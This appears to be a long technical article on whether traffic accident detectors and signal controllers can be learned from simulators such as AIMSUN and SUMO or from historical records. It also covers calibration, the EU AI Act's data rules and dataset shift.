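# Learning decision rules from simulators or from historical data for traffic control and other critical infrastructure

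## Decision rules, traffic simulators and historical records

In traffic control, a decision rule maps sensor readings to a conclusion, such as that an accident has blocked a motorway lane, or to an action, such as lowering the speed limit or extending a green light. Engineers wrote the older rules by hand. A computer can also learn a rule from examples, which may take the form of a readable if-then statement, a decision tree or a neural network.

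The examples used to learn a decision rule can come from historical data or from a simulator. Historical data are records from real sensors, operators' logs and incident reports. A traffic simulator is a program that moves individual vehicles through a road network by rules for following, lane changing and route choice, and it can produce as many accidents as its user wants. But a rule learned from simulated accidents may fail on a real road if the traffic, sensors or accidents there differ from the simulated ones. Power grid operators face a similar choice, since large failures are rare in their records too.

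### A traffic management centre at work

Operators in a traffic management centre monitor the road network largely through detectors at fixed points. *ILP Experiments in Detecting Traffic Problems*, by Džeroski, Jacobs and colleagues, describes one system that uses their data, TRYS, an expert system for Madrid and Barcelona. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. A detector measures flow, the number of vehicles passing per minute, and occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the detector. Double detectors also measure average speed. Every minute a detector sends five values, one for each of the last five minutes. TRYS adds up flow across the lanes of a road section, averages occupancy and speed, and divides flow by the section's capacity to get saturation. If a three-lane section can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour and 80 pass in one minute,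 the hourly rate is 4,800 and the saturation is 80 per cent.

A single reading is rarely enough to diagnose a traffic problem. Low flow can mean an empty road at night or a queue that barely moves. Occupancy distinguishes the two, since it is near zero on the empty road and very high in the queue. Readings from neighbouring sections also help. When a crash blocks a lane, vehicles pile up behind it, so speed falls and occupancy rises at the last detector before the crash, while the vehicles that get past it drive away freely. A rule for detecting accidents can therefore be short: if traffic is slow at one section and fast at the next, something is probably blocking the road between them. Džeroski and colleagues use the term "critical section" for the section that most constrains the road's capacity, for instance because an accident has just happened beyond it. The detection rules in TRYS are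 meant to find this section.

After detecting a problem, the system gives a possible cause and recommends a response. It uses the current state of the control devices: traffic signals at junctions, signals on slip roads and electronic message signs. TRYS advises a human operator, who makes the decision. Other systems act without human approval. A learned signal controller, for example, may change the lights every few seconds.

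The right response to a queue depends on its cause as well as its location. Traffic engineers call rush-hour congestion recurrent because it returns at the same places and times whenever demand exceeds what the road can carry. Non-recurrent congestion follows a crash or another unusual event that reduces capacity. The two can produce identical readings at a single detector, but a blocked lane at eleven in the morning may need an ambulance, a warning to drivers upstream and a diversion, none of which the ordinary evening queue needs. Historical records also contain more data on recurrent congestion, because it occurs every working day.

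### How a simulator produces the same readings

The simulators that matter for this subject are microscopic, meaning they compute each vehicle's movement separately while it is in the network. Džeroski and colleagues used one called AIMSUN. Two others, SUMO and CityFlow, are common in research on traffic signals. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learned signal controllers, uses both.

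The core of such a program is a car-following rule. Under the Krauss rule, which SUMO offers, each driver picks the highest speed that the speed limit and the vehicle's acceleration allow and that would still permit a safe stop if the car in front braked. The driver then goes slower than that by a small random amount. A few parameters set the reaction time, acceleration, braking and size of the random slowdown. Al Rafi and colleagues imitate rain and snow in SUMO by changing these parameters to values from published calibrations. Other rules determine when a vehicle changes lane and which route it takes.

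Simulated detectors then count the vehicles that cross a point and time how long each vehicle covers it, as real detectors do. A learning program therefore receives a table with the same columns from either kind of detector. The AIMSUN model of Barcelona's ring road contained exactly the variables that the city's real system records. Its builders calibrated it on information from that system, which means they adjusted the model's parameters until chosen outputs matched measurements.

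The Krauss rule keeps vehicles at a safe distance by design, so the simulated traffic does not produce crashes on its own. The user adds an accident as a stopped vehicle or a closed lane, and sets its location, start time and duration. The model then generates the queue that forms behind the obstruction. Situations that a simulator generates in this way are called synthetic scenarios.

### Learning from labelled examples

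In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers, called labels. For accident detection, an example might consist of the readings from a road section and its neighbours at one moment, labelled "accident", "congestion" or "no problem". The program looks for a rule that reproduces the labels from the readings. The researcher then tests the rule on examples held back from training.

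The mechanics of learning are easiest to see in a decision tree. The program tries many questions such as "is the speed below 50?", keeps the one that best separates the labels, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this within each group until nearly all the examples in a group have the same label. The finished tree is a series of questions that an engineer can read and dispute. Training a neural network adjusts many numerical weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error a little, and the result is much harder to read. Džeroski and colleagues chose inductive logic programming, a method whose rules can refer to relations such as "the next section downstream", and trained it on accidents simulated in AIMSUN.

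Labelling simulator data takes no extra work, because the user knows where and when the accident began. With historical data, somebody has to supply the labels. An operator's log may give the time at which the operator noticed the crash, some minutes after it happened. The readings from those minutes are then labelled "no problem" although a queue was already growing, and a program that learns from the data learns partly from wrong labels.

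Because accidents are rare, the usual score for a rule, the share of examples it classifies correctly, is also misleading. If one example in a thousand comes from an accident, a rule that never reports an accident is right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless. A test must measure the share of accidents a rule detects and, separately, how often it raises a false alarm.

### Reinforcement learning and the Markov decision process

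Traffic signal control is hard to learn from labelled examples because nobody can say, second by second, what the right light would have been. The benefit of ten more seconds of green depends on the queue that builds up on the cross street afterwards. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of labels. The program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals over time. The result is a policy, a decision rule that chooses actions repeatedly, each of which affects what it observes next.

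The standard way to describe such a problem is as a Markov decision process, which Al Rafi and colleagues break down into observation, action, transition and reward.

The observation is what the controller can read at the moment of decision, such as the number of vehicles waiting in each lane. Al Rafi and colleagues write it as o = h(s), where s is the full state of the junction, including the position and speed of every vehicle, and h is the function that turns that state into sensor readings. A simulator can supply s itself, but a real street has only detectors, which can miscount, break down, or cover only the last stretch before the stop line.

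A signal's action is usually the choice of the next phase, a set of traffic movements that get a green light together. Simulators let a controller switch from any phase to any other. Real signal programs impose minimum green times, clearance intervals and fixed sequences, and some controllers run a countdown before a requested phase takes effect.

The transition is the step from one state to the next, in which some vehicles get across, others stop and new ones arrive. A simulator computes it from the car-following rule and the assumed demand, while on a street it depends on real drivers and the weather. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the junction reached the present state.

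Al Rafi and colleagues express the reward, or score, as R = −Σ wᵢφᵢ, where each φᵢ measures something undesirable, such as delay or emissions, and wᵢ is its weight. The minus sign makes lower values of φᵢ score higher. Choosing the weights is a public policy decision, since a road agency has to balance delay against emissions, safety and fairness. Simulators can compute only some of these terms.

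In one step, for example, the controller might observe 12 vehicles waiting on the main road and 3 on the side road, and give the main road green for ten seconds. Eight vehicles leave and two more arrive on the side road. If the reward is minus the number of vehicles still waiting, the reward for this step is −9. An hour of traffic contains 360 such steps, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ a little below 1. One widely used method, the deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate this total for every available phase, and the controller picks the phase with the highest estimate.

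The estimates are useless early in training, so the controller makes bad choices for long periods, which would cause queues on a real street. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a recent review that lists such exploration on live traffic, imperfect detection and safety requirements among the central obstacles to deployment. Researchers therefore train controllers in simulators. A mismatch between simulator and street in any of the four parts can cause distribution shift, a difference between a rule's training data and the data it receives in use. The resulting loss of performance is known as the simulation-to-reality gap.

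### What each source of data leaves out

Historical records come from real drivers and detectors, including their faults, and contain real accidents, but only a few. A given stretch of motorway may go for months without a serious crash, while a useful rule has to recognise crashes in any lane, at any hour and next to any ramp. Scenario coverage, the share of possible situations that the data represent, is therefore poor for the accidents that the rule must recognise.

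Missing values make this worse. About 20 per cent of the sensors were broken in the system that Džeroski and colleagues worked with, which was one of their three reasons for using simulated data. The second was that administrative obstacles kept them from getting the existing real data immediately. The third was that a simulator can generate a wide range of traffic problems, including accidents that would be unsafe to stage on a public road.

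Historical records have a further limitation for learning rules that act rather than only detect, because they contain only the actions that operators took. If operators always lowered the speed limit to 80 km/h after a crash, the data cannot show what a limit of 60 km/h would have done. Operators also intervene mostly when traffic is already bad, so low speed limits go together with long queues in the data, and a crude analysis might well treat the limits as the cause.

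Researchers can simulate the same crash a hundred times, with different speed limits or heavier traffic, and compare the outcomes. But each scenario includes only things the model can represent. Al Rafi and colleagues study only vehicles and leave pedestrians to future work, so a controller trained in their set-up has no training data on people crossing the road. Simulations also omit events such as a lorry shedding its load across two lanes, or drivers slowing down to look at a crash on the opposite carriageway, unless someone has programmed them in. Whoever creates a simulated data set also decides how common each kind of traffic problem is, for example by making half of them accidents.

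Developers calibrate simulators on historical records, so the two sources are not independent. Those records consist mostly of ordinary traffic, so a simulator can match them closely and still be wrong about how drivers behave in the minutes after a crash. Researchers use simulators because few accidents are recorded, but this shortage also limits how well they can check the simulators.

### Critical infrastructure and the EU's rules on training data

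The European Union's AI Act places demanding duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed by field of use in Annex III. Point 2 of the annex deals with critical infrastructure. According to a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, it covers AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

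The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined the term "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

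It is debatable whether that wording makes a learned signal controller high-risk, since such controllers are usually promoted for shortening journeys. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, classes a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk because it directly affects road safety. A platform that analyses traffic flow but triggers no change in traffic management is not high-risk. An accident detector that only alerts an operator falls somewhere between these two, and none of the road examples matches it. The electricity examples could support either classification. A system that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and only adds to the operator's options, but a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution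 or shutdown is high-risk. The guidelines to which the Commission refers for the general conditions are still a draft, so these classifications may change.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the Act, as amended in the text given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will work. Developers must address the data's origin, their own assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and any gaps that prevent compliance.

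Article 10 does not mention simulated data, but its criteria still apply to them. There is a good case that a calibrated model of Barcelona's ring road represents the geographical setting, but a weaker case that it represents the behavioural setting if its drivers all follow a textbook rule. Developers may also meet the criteria by combining data sets, which seems to allow simulated accidents to be used alongside records of ordinary traffic. If a system involves no training, as with hand-written rules, the criteria apply only to the test data.

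These duties do not bind anyone yet. The amending regulation moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, says the main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Systems in service before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Public bodies run many of Europe's traffic management centres, so the 2030 date is likely to matter for signal controllers already in use.

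## Accident rules learned and tested inside one simulator

In their 1998 experiments on Barcelona's ring road, Džeroski and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the incident-detection rules that experts had written by hand for TRYS. The experiments did not cover TRYS's separate knowledge bases for summarising sensor data, diagnosing incidents, predicting how traffic will develop and recommending control actions. The training and test examples both came from the AIMSUN model of the ring road.

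### Nine accidents and two queues

The team first simulated nine accidents and two cases of congestion at two off-ramps. Each example listed the speed, occupancy and saturation of every section in the area at one moment, and which section was critical. The team converted the readings into categories such as "low" and "high", using thresholds that TRYS's experts had set. A learning program called CLAUDIEN then generated every valid rule of a form the team had prescribed. Three of its rules covered all nine accidents, and two covered both cases of congestion.

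CLAUDIEN expressed its rules in the logic language Prolog. In English, one of them reads: there is an accident just beyond section X if

- X is the last section before an off-ramp,
- traffic at X is not fast,
- traffic at the next section of the main road is fast, and
- the ramp carries little traffic for its capacity.

The two speed conditions are the usual sign of a blockage between two detectors. The ramp condition rules out a queue of drivers leaving the road, which could also slow traffic at X while the main road beyond it stayed clear.

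The experts already knew all five rules. Džeroski and colleagues took this as encouragement to continue, which seems fair, since there would have been little reason to continue if the program had produced nonsense from clean data. But the researchers had made the program's task easier. They used the experts' thresholds to define what counted as fast, and they limited the form of the rules. The rules also had to fit only eleven examples, and the team held none back for testing.

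### 5,952 examples from the ring road

The second data set contained 62 accidents and 66 cases of congestion, now at on-ramps and on ordinary highway sections as well as at off-ramps. Each of the 5,952 examples was one road section at a particular moment, labelled as critical because of an accident, critical because of congestion, or not critical. The learning program, TILDE, this time chose its own thresholds. It builds decision trees that can test conditions on neighbouring sections, such as how much occupancy changes from one section to the next.

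The team used six-fold cross-validation. They divided the examples into six parts, trained a tree on five, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

| True state of the section | Examples | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Critical because of an accident | 62 | 38 (61%) |
| Critical because of congestion | 66 | about 53 (80%) |
| Not critical | 5,824 | 5,785 (99.3%) |

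Overall, the trees were correct about 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 97.8 per cent that a rule that never reported a problem would have scored.

The trees never classified an accident as congestion or congestion as an accident, so they labelled all 24 missed accident sections as not critical. An operator who relied on them would have received no alert for those sections. Džeroski and colleagues did not explain why accidents were harder to detect. Timing may be part of the reason, because the trees used only current readings and a queue takes time to grow back from a crash to the nearest detector. A section can therefore be critical in the simulator's records before its detectors show anything unusual. The team listed using readings over several minutes as a next step.

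In a second test, TILDE had to distinguish accidents from congestion using only the 128 critical sections. It correctly classified 96.7 per cent of the accidents and 96.9 per cent of the congestions. One of the six trees was very short. It classified a section as an accident if saturation was below 42.75 or if it was an ordinary highway section, and as congestion otherwise.

The saturation threshold makes physical sense, because a road at rush hour carries about as many vehicles as it can, while a crash holds the flow below the road's normal capacity. But the exact number depends on which accidents the team simulated. On a three-lane section with a capacity of 6,000 vehicles an hour, a saturation of 42.75 per cent means 2,565 vehicles an hour. A crash that blocks two lanes lets through about 2,000, which is below the threshold. A crash that blocks one lane could let through up to 4,000 if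 drivers pass it at normal speed, and near a ramp the tree would classify the resulting queue as congestion. If real crashes took away less capacity than the simulated ones, the threshold would be too low for a real road.

The exception for highway sections is more worrying. It can be accurate only if the data contained hardly any rush-hour congestion on busy highway sections away from the ramps, which depended on the scenarios the team generated. A real ring road may well have a regular evening queue far from any ramp, for instance where the road loses a lane, and this tree would report that queue as an accident every working day.

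Cross-validation cannot detect such a problem, because the held-back examples come from the same mixture of scenarios. The training and test data may also have overlapped somewhat. Sections from the same simulated crash resemble each other, and Džeroski and colleagues do not say whether they kept those sections together when they split the data.

### The comparison of learning programs

In a follow-up paper from the same year, *Detecting Traffic Problems with ILP*, Džeroski, Jacobs and colleagues (1998) applied three inductive logic programming programs to the detection task. They compared these with a propositional learner, a program that needs every example as one row of a table with fixed columns.

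Road networks fit badly into such a table. In TRYS a section can have more than two next or previous sections, so the table would need columns for neighbours that most sections do not have, and someone would have to decide which neighbour goes in which column. *How to Upgrade Propositional Learners to First Order Logic* (Van Laer and De Raedt, 2000) explains this difficulty in general terms and describes ICL, a relational program that avoids it. To learn rules for one class, such as accidents, ICL looks for a rule that covers as many accident examples and as few others as possible. It starts with a rule that covers everything, adds conditions one at a time, and keeps only the few best candidates at each step. After finding a good rule, it sets aside the accidents that the rule covers and searches again among the rest.

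Van Laer and De Raedt list traffic problem detection among ICL's successful experiments, but they are not neutral judges, since they developed the program and Van Laer also co-wrote the follow-up paper. Comparing learning programs can show which one makes the best use of a given set of examples, and whether information about neighbouring sections helps. It cannot show whether the learned rules would work on real roads, which is what matters to a road agency. All the programs learn from the same examples, so if the simulated drivers behave unrealistically after a crash, every program learns from that behaviour.

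### About 440 false alarms a day

The trees misclassified 39 of the 5,824 non-critical sections, or 0.67 per cent. A monitoring system has to check every section every minute, so even this small error rate would produce frequent false alarms. The 62 accidents and 66 congestions suggest that the data consisted of 128 snapshots of the road, each covering 46 or 47 sections. If so, the trees raised about 0.3 false alarms per snapshot (39 ÷ 128). With one snapshot a minute, or 1,440 a day, the system would raise about 440 false alarms a day, roughly one every three minutes.

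This figure is based on the assumption that the trees make as many mistakes in quiet traffic as they did in the test. Each test snapshot appears to have contained a problem, and the sections around a problem are probably the easiest to misjudge, because they are also slow and crowded. At three in the morning there might be almost no false alarms. Some of the 39 errors may also have come from a tree picking the section next to the critical one. Each such pick counted as both a missed problem and a false alarm, although an operator who looked at the cameras would have found the crash. Džeroski and colleagues do not report where the errors occurred.

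A system could also wait for two alarms in a row before alerting anyone, although this would delay every real alert by a minute. If errors in successive minutes were independent, the false alarm rate per section would fall to 0.67 per cent squared, or about three false alarms a day for the whole road. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a tree that misclassifies a section at 8:00 because of an unusual ramp or a slow lorry will probably misclassify it again at 8:01. The true number could therefore be anywhere between 3 and 440 a day, and isolated snapshots cannot narrow the range.

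Broken detectors, which the simulated data did not include, would probably add false alarms. If one of three lane detectors fails and TRYS counts its missing value as zero, a section with a true saturation of 60 per cent appears to be at about 40 per cent. This is below the short tree's threshold of 42.75, so the fault looks like an accident. *Data Acquisition, Interfacing and Pre-Processing of Highway Traffic* describes a separate processing step for such faults, because raw highway data contain gaps, biases and transmission errors. Džeroski and colleagues proposed, but did not test, learning redundant rules so that when one rule lacks a reading, another can replace it.

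For an operator, the number of false alarms may matter as much as the number of accidents found. *Metric selection for incident detection systems*, from AIMSUN's developer, warns against overwhelming operators with false detections. In the Barcelona test, about 91 of 130 alarms (70 per cent) were correct, but that share would fall on a road where problems are rarer than in the test data.

Learning is also harder because accidents are scarce relative to ordinary readings. *Automatic traffic incident detection based on nFOIL*, a later study of another relational learner using both simulated and recorded data, found the program sensitive to this imbalance. The study tried to compensate by resampling the examples and combining several models.

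### Calibration and the GEH statistic

Džeroski and colleagues defended using simulated data by saying that the simulator was "very realistic" and that its builders had calibrated it on real-world data. They did not say which measurements the simulator matched or how closely.

1. Modellers draw the road network with its lanes, ramps, speed limits and detectors.
2. They estimate how many vehicles travel between each entrance and each exit in each period, from counts, surveys or older models.
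3. They run the model several times with different random numbers and record the simulated traffic at the positions of the real detectors.
4. They compare the simulated values with the real ones.
5. They adjust the parameters and run the model again. Reaction times and following distances change how many vehicles a bottleneck lets through, while other parameters affect route choice and speed.
6. When the match is good enough, they check the model against a day whose data they have not used.

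The second step takes a lot of work. Torrent-Fontbona, Frade and Casas (2022), who work for Aimsun, write that modelling demand accurately takes significant time and resources, and that adjusting a large real-time simulation to rapidly changing demand often makes it less accurate. They use this to argue for machine learning models that forecast traffic without a simulator, so they have some interest in emphasising the difficulty.

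For the comparison in the fourth step, traffic engineers often use the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers, who devised it in London in the 1970s. If M is the modelled number of vehicles per hour and C the counted number, then

GEH = √( 2(M − C)² / (M + C) ).

Suppose the model sends 1,850 vehicles an hour past a detector that counted 1,700. The difference is 150, so the numerator is 2 × 150² = 45,000. Dividing by 3,550 gives about 12.7, and the square root is about 3.6. This is below the usual threshold of 5, so the detector passes. A model is commonly required to pass at 85 per cent or more of the locations. Aimsun's *Machine Learning for Traffic Forecasting* still uses the measure, reporting the share of values below 5 as a score for its forecasts.

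The formula is a compromise between absolute and percentage error. A difference of 150 vehicles matters little on a motorway but a great deal on a side street, while a 50 per cent error may be trivial on a road with ten cars an hour. The formula therefore allows larger percentage errors in light traffic. The model can still pass if it is about 210 vehicles (12 per cent) too high against a count of 1,700, or about 67 vehicles (45 per cent) too high against a count of 150.

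Calibration of this kind is evidence that the model puts about the right number of vehicles on each part of the road in ordinary traffic. Without that, a simulated accident would be hard to take seriously, but an accident detector also depends on other things.

An hourly count does not show how traffic varies within the hour. If a carriageway that can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour normally carries 1,700, a crash that closes it completely from 8:10 to 8:20 will make about 280 vehicles wait. After the road reopens, there is enough spare capacity for all of them to pass before 9:00, so the count for the hour is still 1,700. A model without the crash would match that count exactly, although the minute-by-minute readings that a detector uses would be very different.

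Counts also leave out speed and occupancy. In TILDE's trees for the three-way task, speed appeared 60 times, the change in occupancy between sections 57 times and saturation 54 times. Of these, only saturation comes directly from the number of vehicles. The modellers may have compared speeds and occupancies too, but a good GEH value does not show whether they matched.

A simulator that matches all three quantities on ordinary days may still misrepresent how drivers get past a crash. Drivers may merge early or at the last moment, and they may creep past a damaged car or accelerate as soon as they have a gap. These choices determine how many vehicles get past, which in turn affects how fast the queue grows and what the detectors on both sides of the crash measure.

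Diversion is another gap. According to *Incident Warning Systems*, an accident review from the European HOPES project, drivers who receive a warning are expected to slow down, leave more distance, pay more attention or take another route. If many of them leave the ring road, the queue behind the crash will be shorter and the ramps busier than in a model whose drivers keep to their routes. The accident rule quoted earlier requires little traffic on the ramp, so it could fail when the warning signs work well and drivers use that off-ramp to avoid the crash.

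A crash can cause a second one at the tail of the queue, where fast traffic meets stationary cars. AIMSUN's car-following rule, like the Krauss rule, prevents such crashes. *Assessment of Incident Management Strategies Using AIMSUN*, by Barceló, Ferrer and colleagues, describes PRIME, a European project whose aims included estimating the probability of an incident in real time. A model whose drivers never collide cannot supply that probability, so it has to come from accident records or some other measure of danger.

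### What SUMO does with collisions and stuck vehicles

Some behaviour in a simulator comes from software settings, not from how drivers behave. SUMO can register a collision if, for example, a user changes the parameters so that vehicles follow each other too closely. By default, SUMO then "teleports" the vehicle behind, taking it off the road and putting it back further along its route where there is space. The lane stays open and no queue forms. Users can choose a different response, such as only recording a warning or removing the vehicles, and can make the vehicles stand still for a set time first.

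SUMO also teleports vehicles that get stuck, by default after 300 seconds without being able to move. This is a sensible way to clear gridlock caused by small errors in a road model, since one badly drawn junction might otherwise halt a whole simulated city. But it can distort a simulated accident. SUMO does not teleport a vehicle that stops on purpose to represent the accident, but it does teleport cars stuck behind it. If the first car has no way round, it disappears after five minutes and reappears beyond the blockage, and the next car takes its place. A rule trained on these data would be fitted to traffic in which a few vehicles get past even a completely blocked road. Users can switch teleporting off if they know about it.

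The setting can also affect a signal controller in training. If the controller keeps a side street on red for more than five minutes, SUMO removes the waiting car from the approach, and the car no longer adds to the delay there. The controller's score is then better than it should be.

### Two signal controllers from 2026

Researchers who study traffic signals still commonly run their tests inside one simulator. Two recent studies show what they now take from real measurements and what they still take from a simulator's defaults.

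Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for a real four-way junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. The layout came from OpenStreetMap and the traffic volumes from hourly counts by sensors under the road. The signal phases ran in a fixed order, and the controller set the length of each green light between 15 and 60 seconds. In the SUMO simulator, it reduced average delay by 46 per cent compared with a fixed timetable and by 34 per cent compared with a simple rule that gave longer queues more green time. The improvements persisted when Alsaqabi raised or lowered demand by 15 per cent and when a controller trained on weekday traffic was tested on weekend traffic.

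Alsaqabi acknowledges several limits of the study. The rate at which queues move off at a green light came from SUMO's defaults. Nobody had checked the shares of vehicles turning left and right against observations at the junction. All vehicles were identical passenger cars, and every driver obeyed the signals. The study excluded sensor failures, incidents, bad weather and special events. Alsaqabi says a comparison with real queues and delays would be the most rigorous test, but would need the authorities' approval and more data than the available counts.

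The default for moving off determines how many cars can cross during a green light. Suppose, for illustration, that simulated drivers cross the stop line every 2 seconds and drivers at the real junction every 2.4 seconds. A 30-second green then clears 15 cars per lane in the simulator but only 12 or 13 on the street. If an approach operates at 90 per cent of its capacity in the simulator, the same traffic is 108 per cent of its capacity on the street, and the queue grows for as long as that demand lasts. The error has the same effect on the approach as 20 per cent more traffic, which is outside the 15 per cent range of the test. A modest error in one default could therefore undo a result that seemed robust.

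SUMO also gives the controller the exact number of halted vehicles in each lane and their total waiting time. The sensors at the junction provide aggregate counts of passing vehicles, although Alsaqabi describes the simulated quantities as ones that would be available in practice. A real controller would therefore have to estimate the queue, and its estimates would contain errors that were absent from its training.

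The 300-second rule is probably harmless here. Because the phases come in a fixed order and no green lasts longer than 60 seconds, the first car in a queue waits at most about 190 seconds.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) gave their controller more freedom by letting it choose, at each decision, which pair of compatible movements would get green next, within the same safety constraints as a field controller. In principle, it could keep a movement with little traffic waiting past SUMO's limit, especially early in training. The junction was hypothetical, so the team had nothing to calibrate against and kept SUMO's default car-following parameters.

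They did, however, test whether a controller still works when drivers come from and go to different places, which many studies leave out. They described each demand pattern by a table of traffic volumes between the approaches and measured the difference between two tables on a scale from 0, for identical patterns, towards 1. They trained one controller only on pattern A and a second on patterns A, B and C. For comparison they used actuated control, in which detectors extend or end a green light by fixed rules, and optimised its timings separately for every test pattern.

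On pattern A, the controller trained on A alone and the one trained on three patterns both reduced delay for every movement, by between 11 and 32 per cent. The controller trained on A alone also did well on pattern E, which differed from A by only 0.216. On pattern D, which differed from A by 0.603, it caused longer delays than actuated control for traffic from the west going straight or turning left. The controller trained on three patterns beat actuated control for most movements on pattern D, but did slightly worse for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour, which have little influence on the total delay it was trained to reduce.

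Kwesiga and colleagues' second controller, trained on three demand patterns, coped with moderately new demand. Their measurements do not support their broader conclusion that varied training makes a controller robust even to highly dissimilar demand. Pattern D is far from pattern A, but it differs by only 0.349 from pattern B, which the second controller was trained on. The other two test patterns are each at least as close to one of that controller's training patterns. Kwesiga and colleagues did not test it on demand as new to it as pattern D was to the first controller. Every run also used the same car-following parameters, so the study does not show whether training on varied demand prepares a controller for different drivers.

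### How far a simulated test can be trusted

Failures inside a simulator are informative. When the controller trained on pattern A did badly on pattern D, the junction, drivers and sensors were unchanged, so the new demand pattern must have been the cause. That cause would be hard to isolate in a street experiment, because weather, roadworks and drivers' habits change at the same time. There is also little reason to expect the controller to do better in real traffic, or to expect TILDE to detect accidents there like those in the 24 sections it missed when every simulated detector was working.

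Good results are harder to interpret, because the same assumptions about drivers generate the training and the test data. If those assumptions are wrong, a rule that has learned the error will still score well in the test. Comparisons between two controllers are somewhat safer than absolute figures, since both controllers face the same unrealistic drivers, and a 34 per cent advantage leaves some room for error. But the learned controller has had more opportunity to adapt to the simulator. Alsaqabi trained it for 500,000 steps in SUMO and tuned only a single threshold of the queue-based rule. If SUMO has a peculiarity that shortens delays there but not on the street, the learned controller is much more likely to have learned to exploit it.

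Simulating more accidents would only give a more precise estimate of how well the trees find accidents in AIMSUN's model of Barcelona. The trees found 38 of 62 accident sections, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 49 to 73 per cent. With 6,200 simulated accidents and the same detection rate, it would shrink to between 60 and 63 per cent. The rate on the real ring road could still lie well outside that interval, and more runs of the same model could not show whether it does.

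## What theory says about moving a rule from simulation to the road

Mathematics can show what would have to be true for a rule learned in a simulator to work well on the road. Most of the relevant results come from statistics and machine learning, where researchers had uses such as spam filters and medical tests in mind. The results carry over to traffic because they depend only on how the training data differ from the data the rule is later applied to.

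### Three kinds of distribution shift

Here x stands for the readings from a road section and y for the label, such as "accident" or "no accident". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of finding particular readings together with a particular label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as a difference in this distribution between training and use. It classifies shifts partly by whether the label causes the readings, as when a disease produces symptoms, or the readings cause the label, as when a credit card customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud.

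Detecting an accident is like making a diagnosis, because the crash causes the queue that appears in the readings. Whether a queue will reach the next junction within ten minutes depends on how much traffic there is now, so forecasting traffic is like the fraud case.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the readings changes but their link to the label, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a team trains the queue forecast on simulated mornings with moderate traffic, and the real road is usually much busier. A given flow leads to a long queue as often as it did in the simulator, but most flows on the real road were rare in the training data. The team can fix this by simulating more busy mornings.

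Prior probability shift means that the labels change in frequency while the distribution of readings for each label stays the same. Džeroski and colleagues simulated about as many accidents as queues, so even if each simulated crash looked just like a real one, the proportion of accidents to queues would be wrong for a real ring road.

Concept shift means that the link between readings and labels changes. For example, if real drivers get past a damaged car faster than simulated drivers do, a real crash near a ramp might leave saturation at 55 per cent. The short Barcelona tree, which has a threshold of 42.75, would then classify the crash as congestion.

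Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three. They currently regard the problem as impossible to solve when the frequencies and the link change together, though they also think such cases are rarer. They may well not be rare for simulated accidents, because a modeller chose how many there are and a car-following rule determines what they look like. "Impossible" is too strong for a road agency that can collect labels from its own road, but fair for one that has only the simulator.

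Faulty equipment can also cause a shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that when sensors fail at different rates, some parts of an area are over-represented in the data. Historical records from Barcelona, where many sensors were broken, would have had this flaw.

### Correcting for the real frequency of accidents

A data set in which half the examples are accidents is convenient for training. But a rule that learns from it will greatly overstate the probability of an accident on a road where accidents are rare. If nothing except the frequency has changed, Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction:

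odds in use = odds from the rule × (real odds of an accident ÷ odds of an accident in training)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A rule trained on half accidents and half other cases might give a particular reading a 90 per cent probability of being an accident, which is odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The overall odds of an accident were 1 in training, but if one case in 10,000 on the real road is an accident, they are 1 ÷ 9,999 there, or about 0.0001. Multiplying the rule's odds by the real odds and dividing by the training odds gives corrected odds of 9 × 0.0001 ÷ 1 = 0.0009, a probability of about 0.09 per cent. On average, about one in 1,100 such readings would be an accident.

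The correction changes where the alert threshold should be but keeps readings in the same order of suspicion, so it cannot make a detector better at telling accidents from other traffic. To reach a corrected probability of 50 per cent, the rule would have to give 99.99 per cent before the correction, and few training sets are large enough to make such a figure reliable. But if a missed accident is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the agency should alert the operator whenever the corrected probability is above about 0.1 per cent. The reading in the example falls just below that threshold, while a reading that the rule puts at 95 per cent would pass, with 0.19 per cent after the correction.

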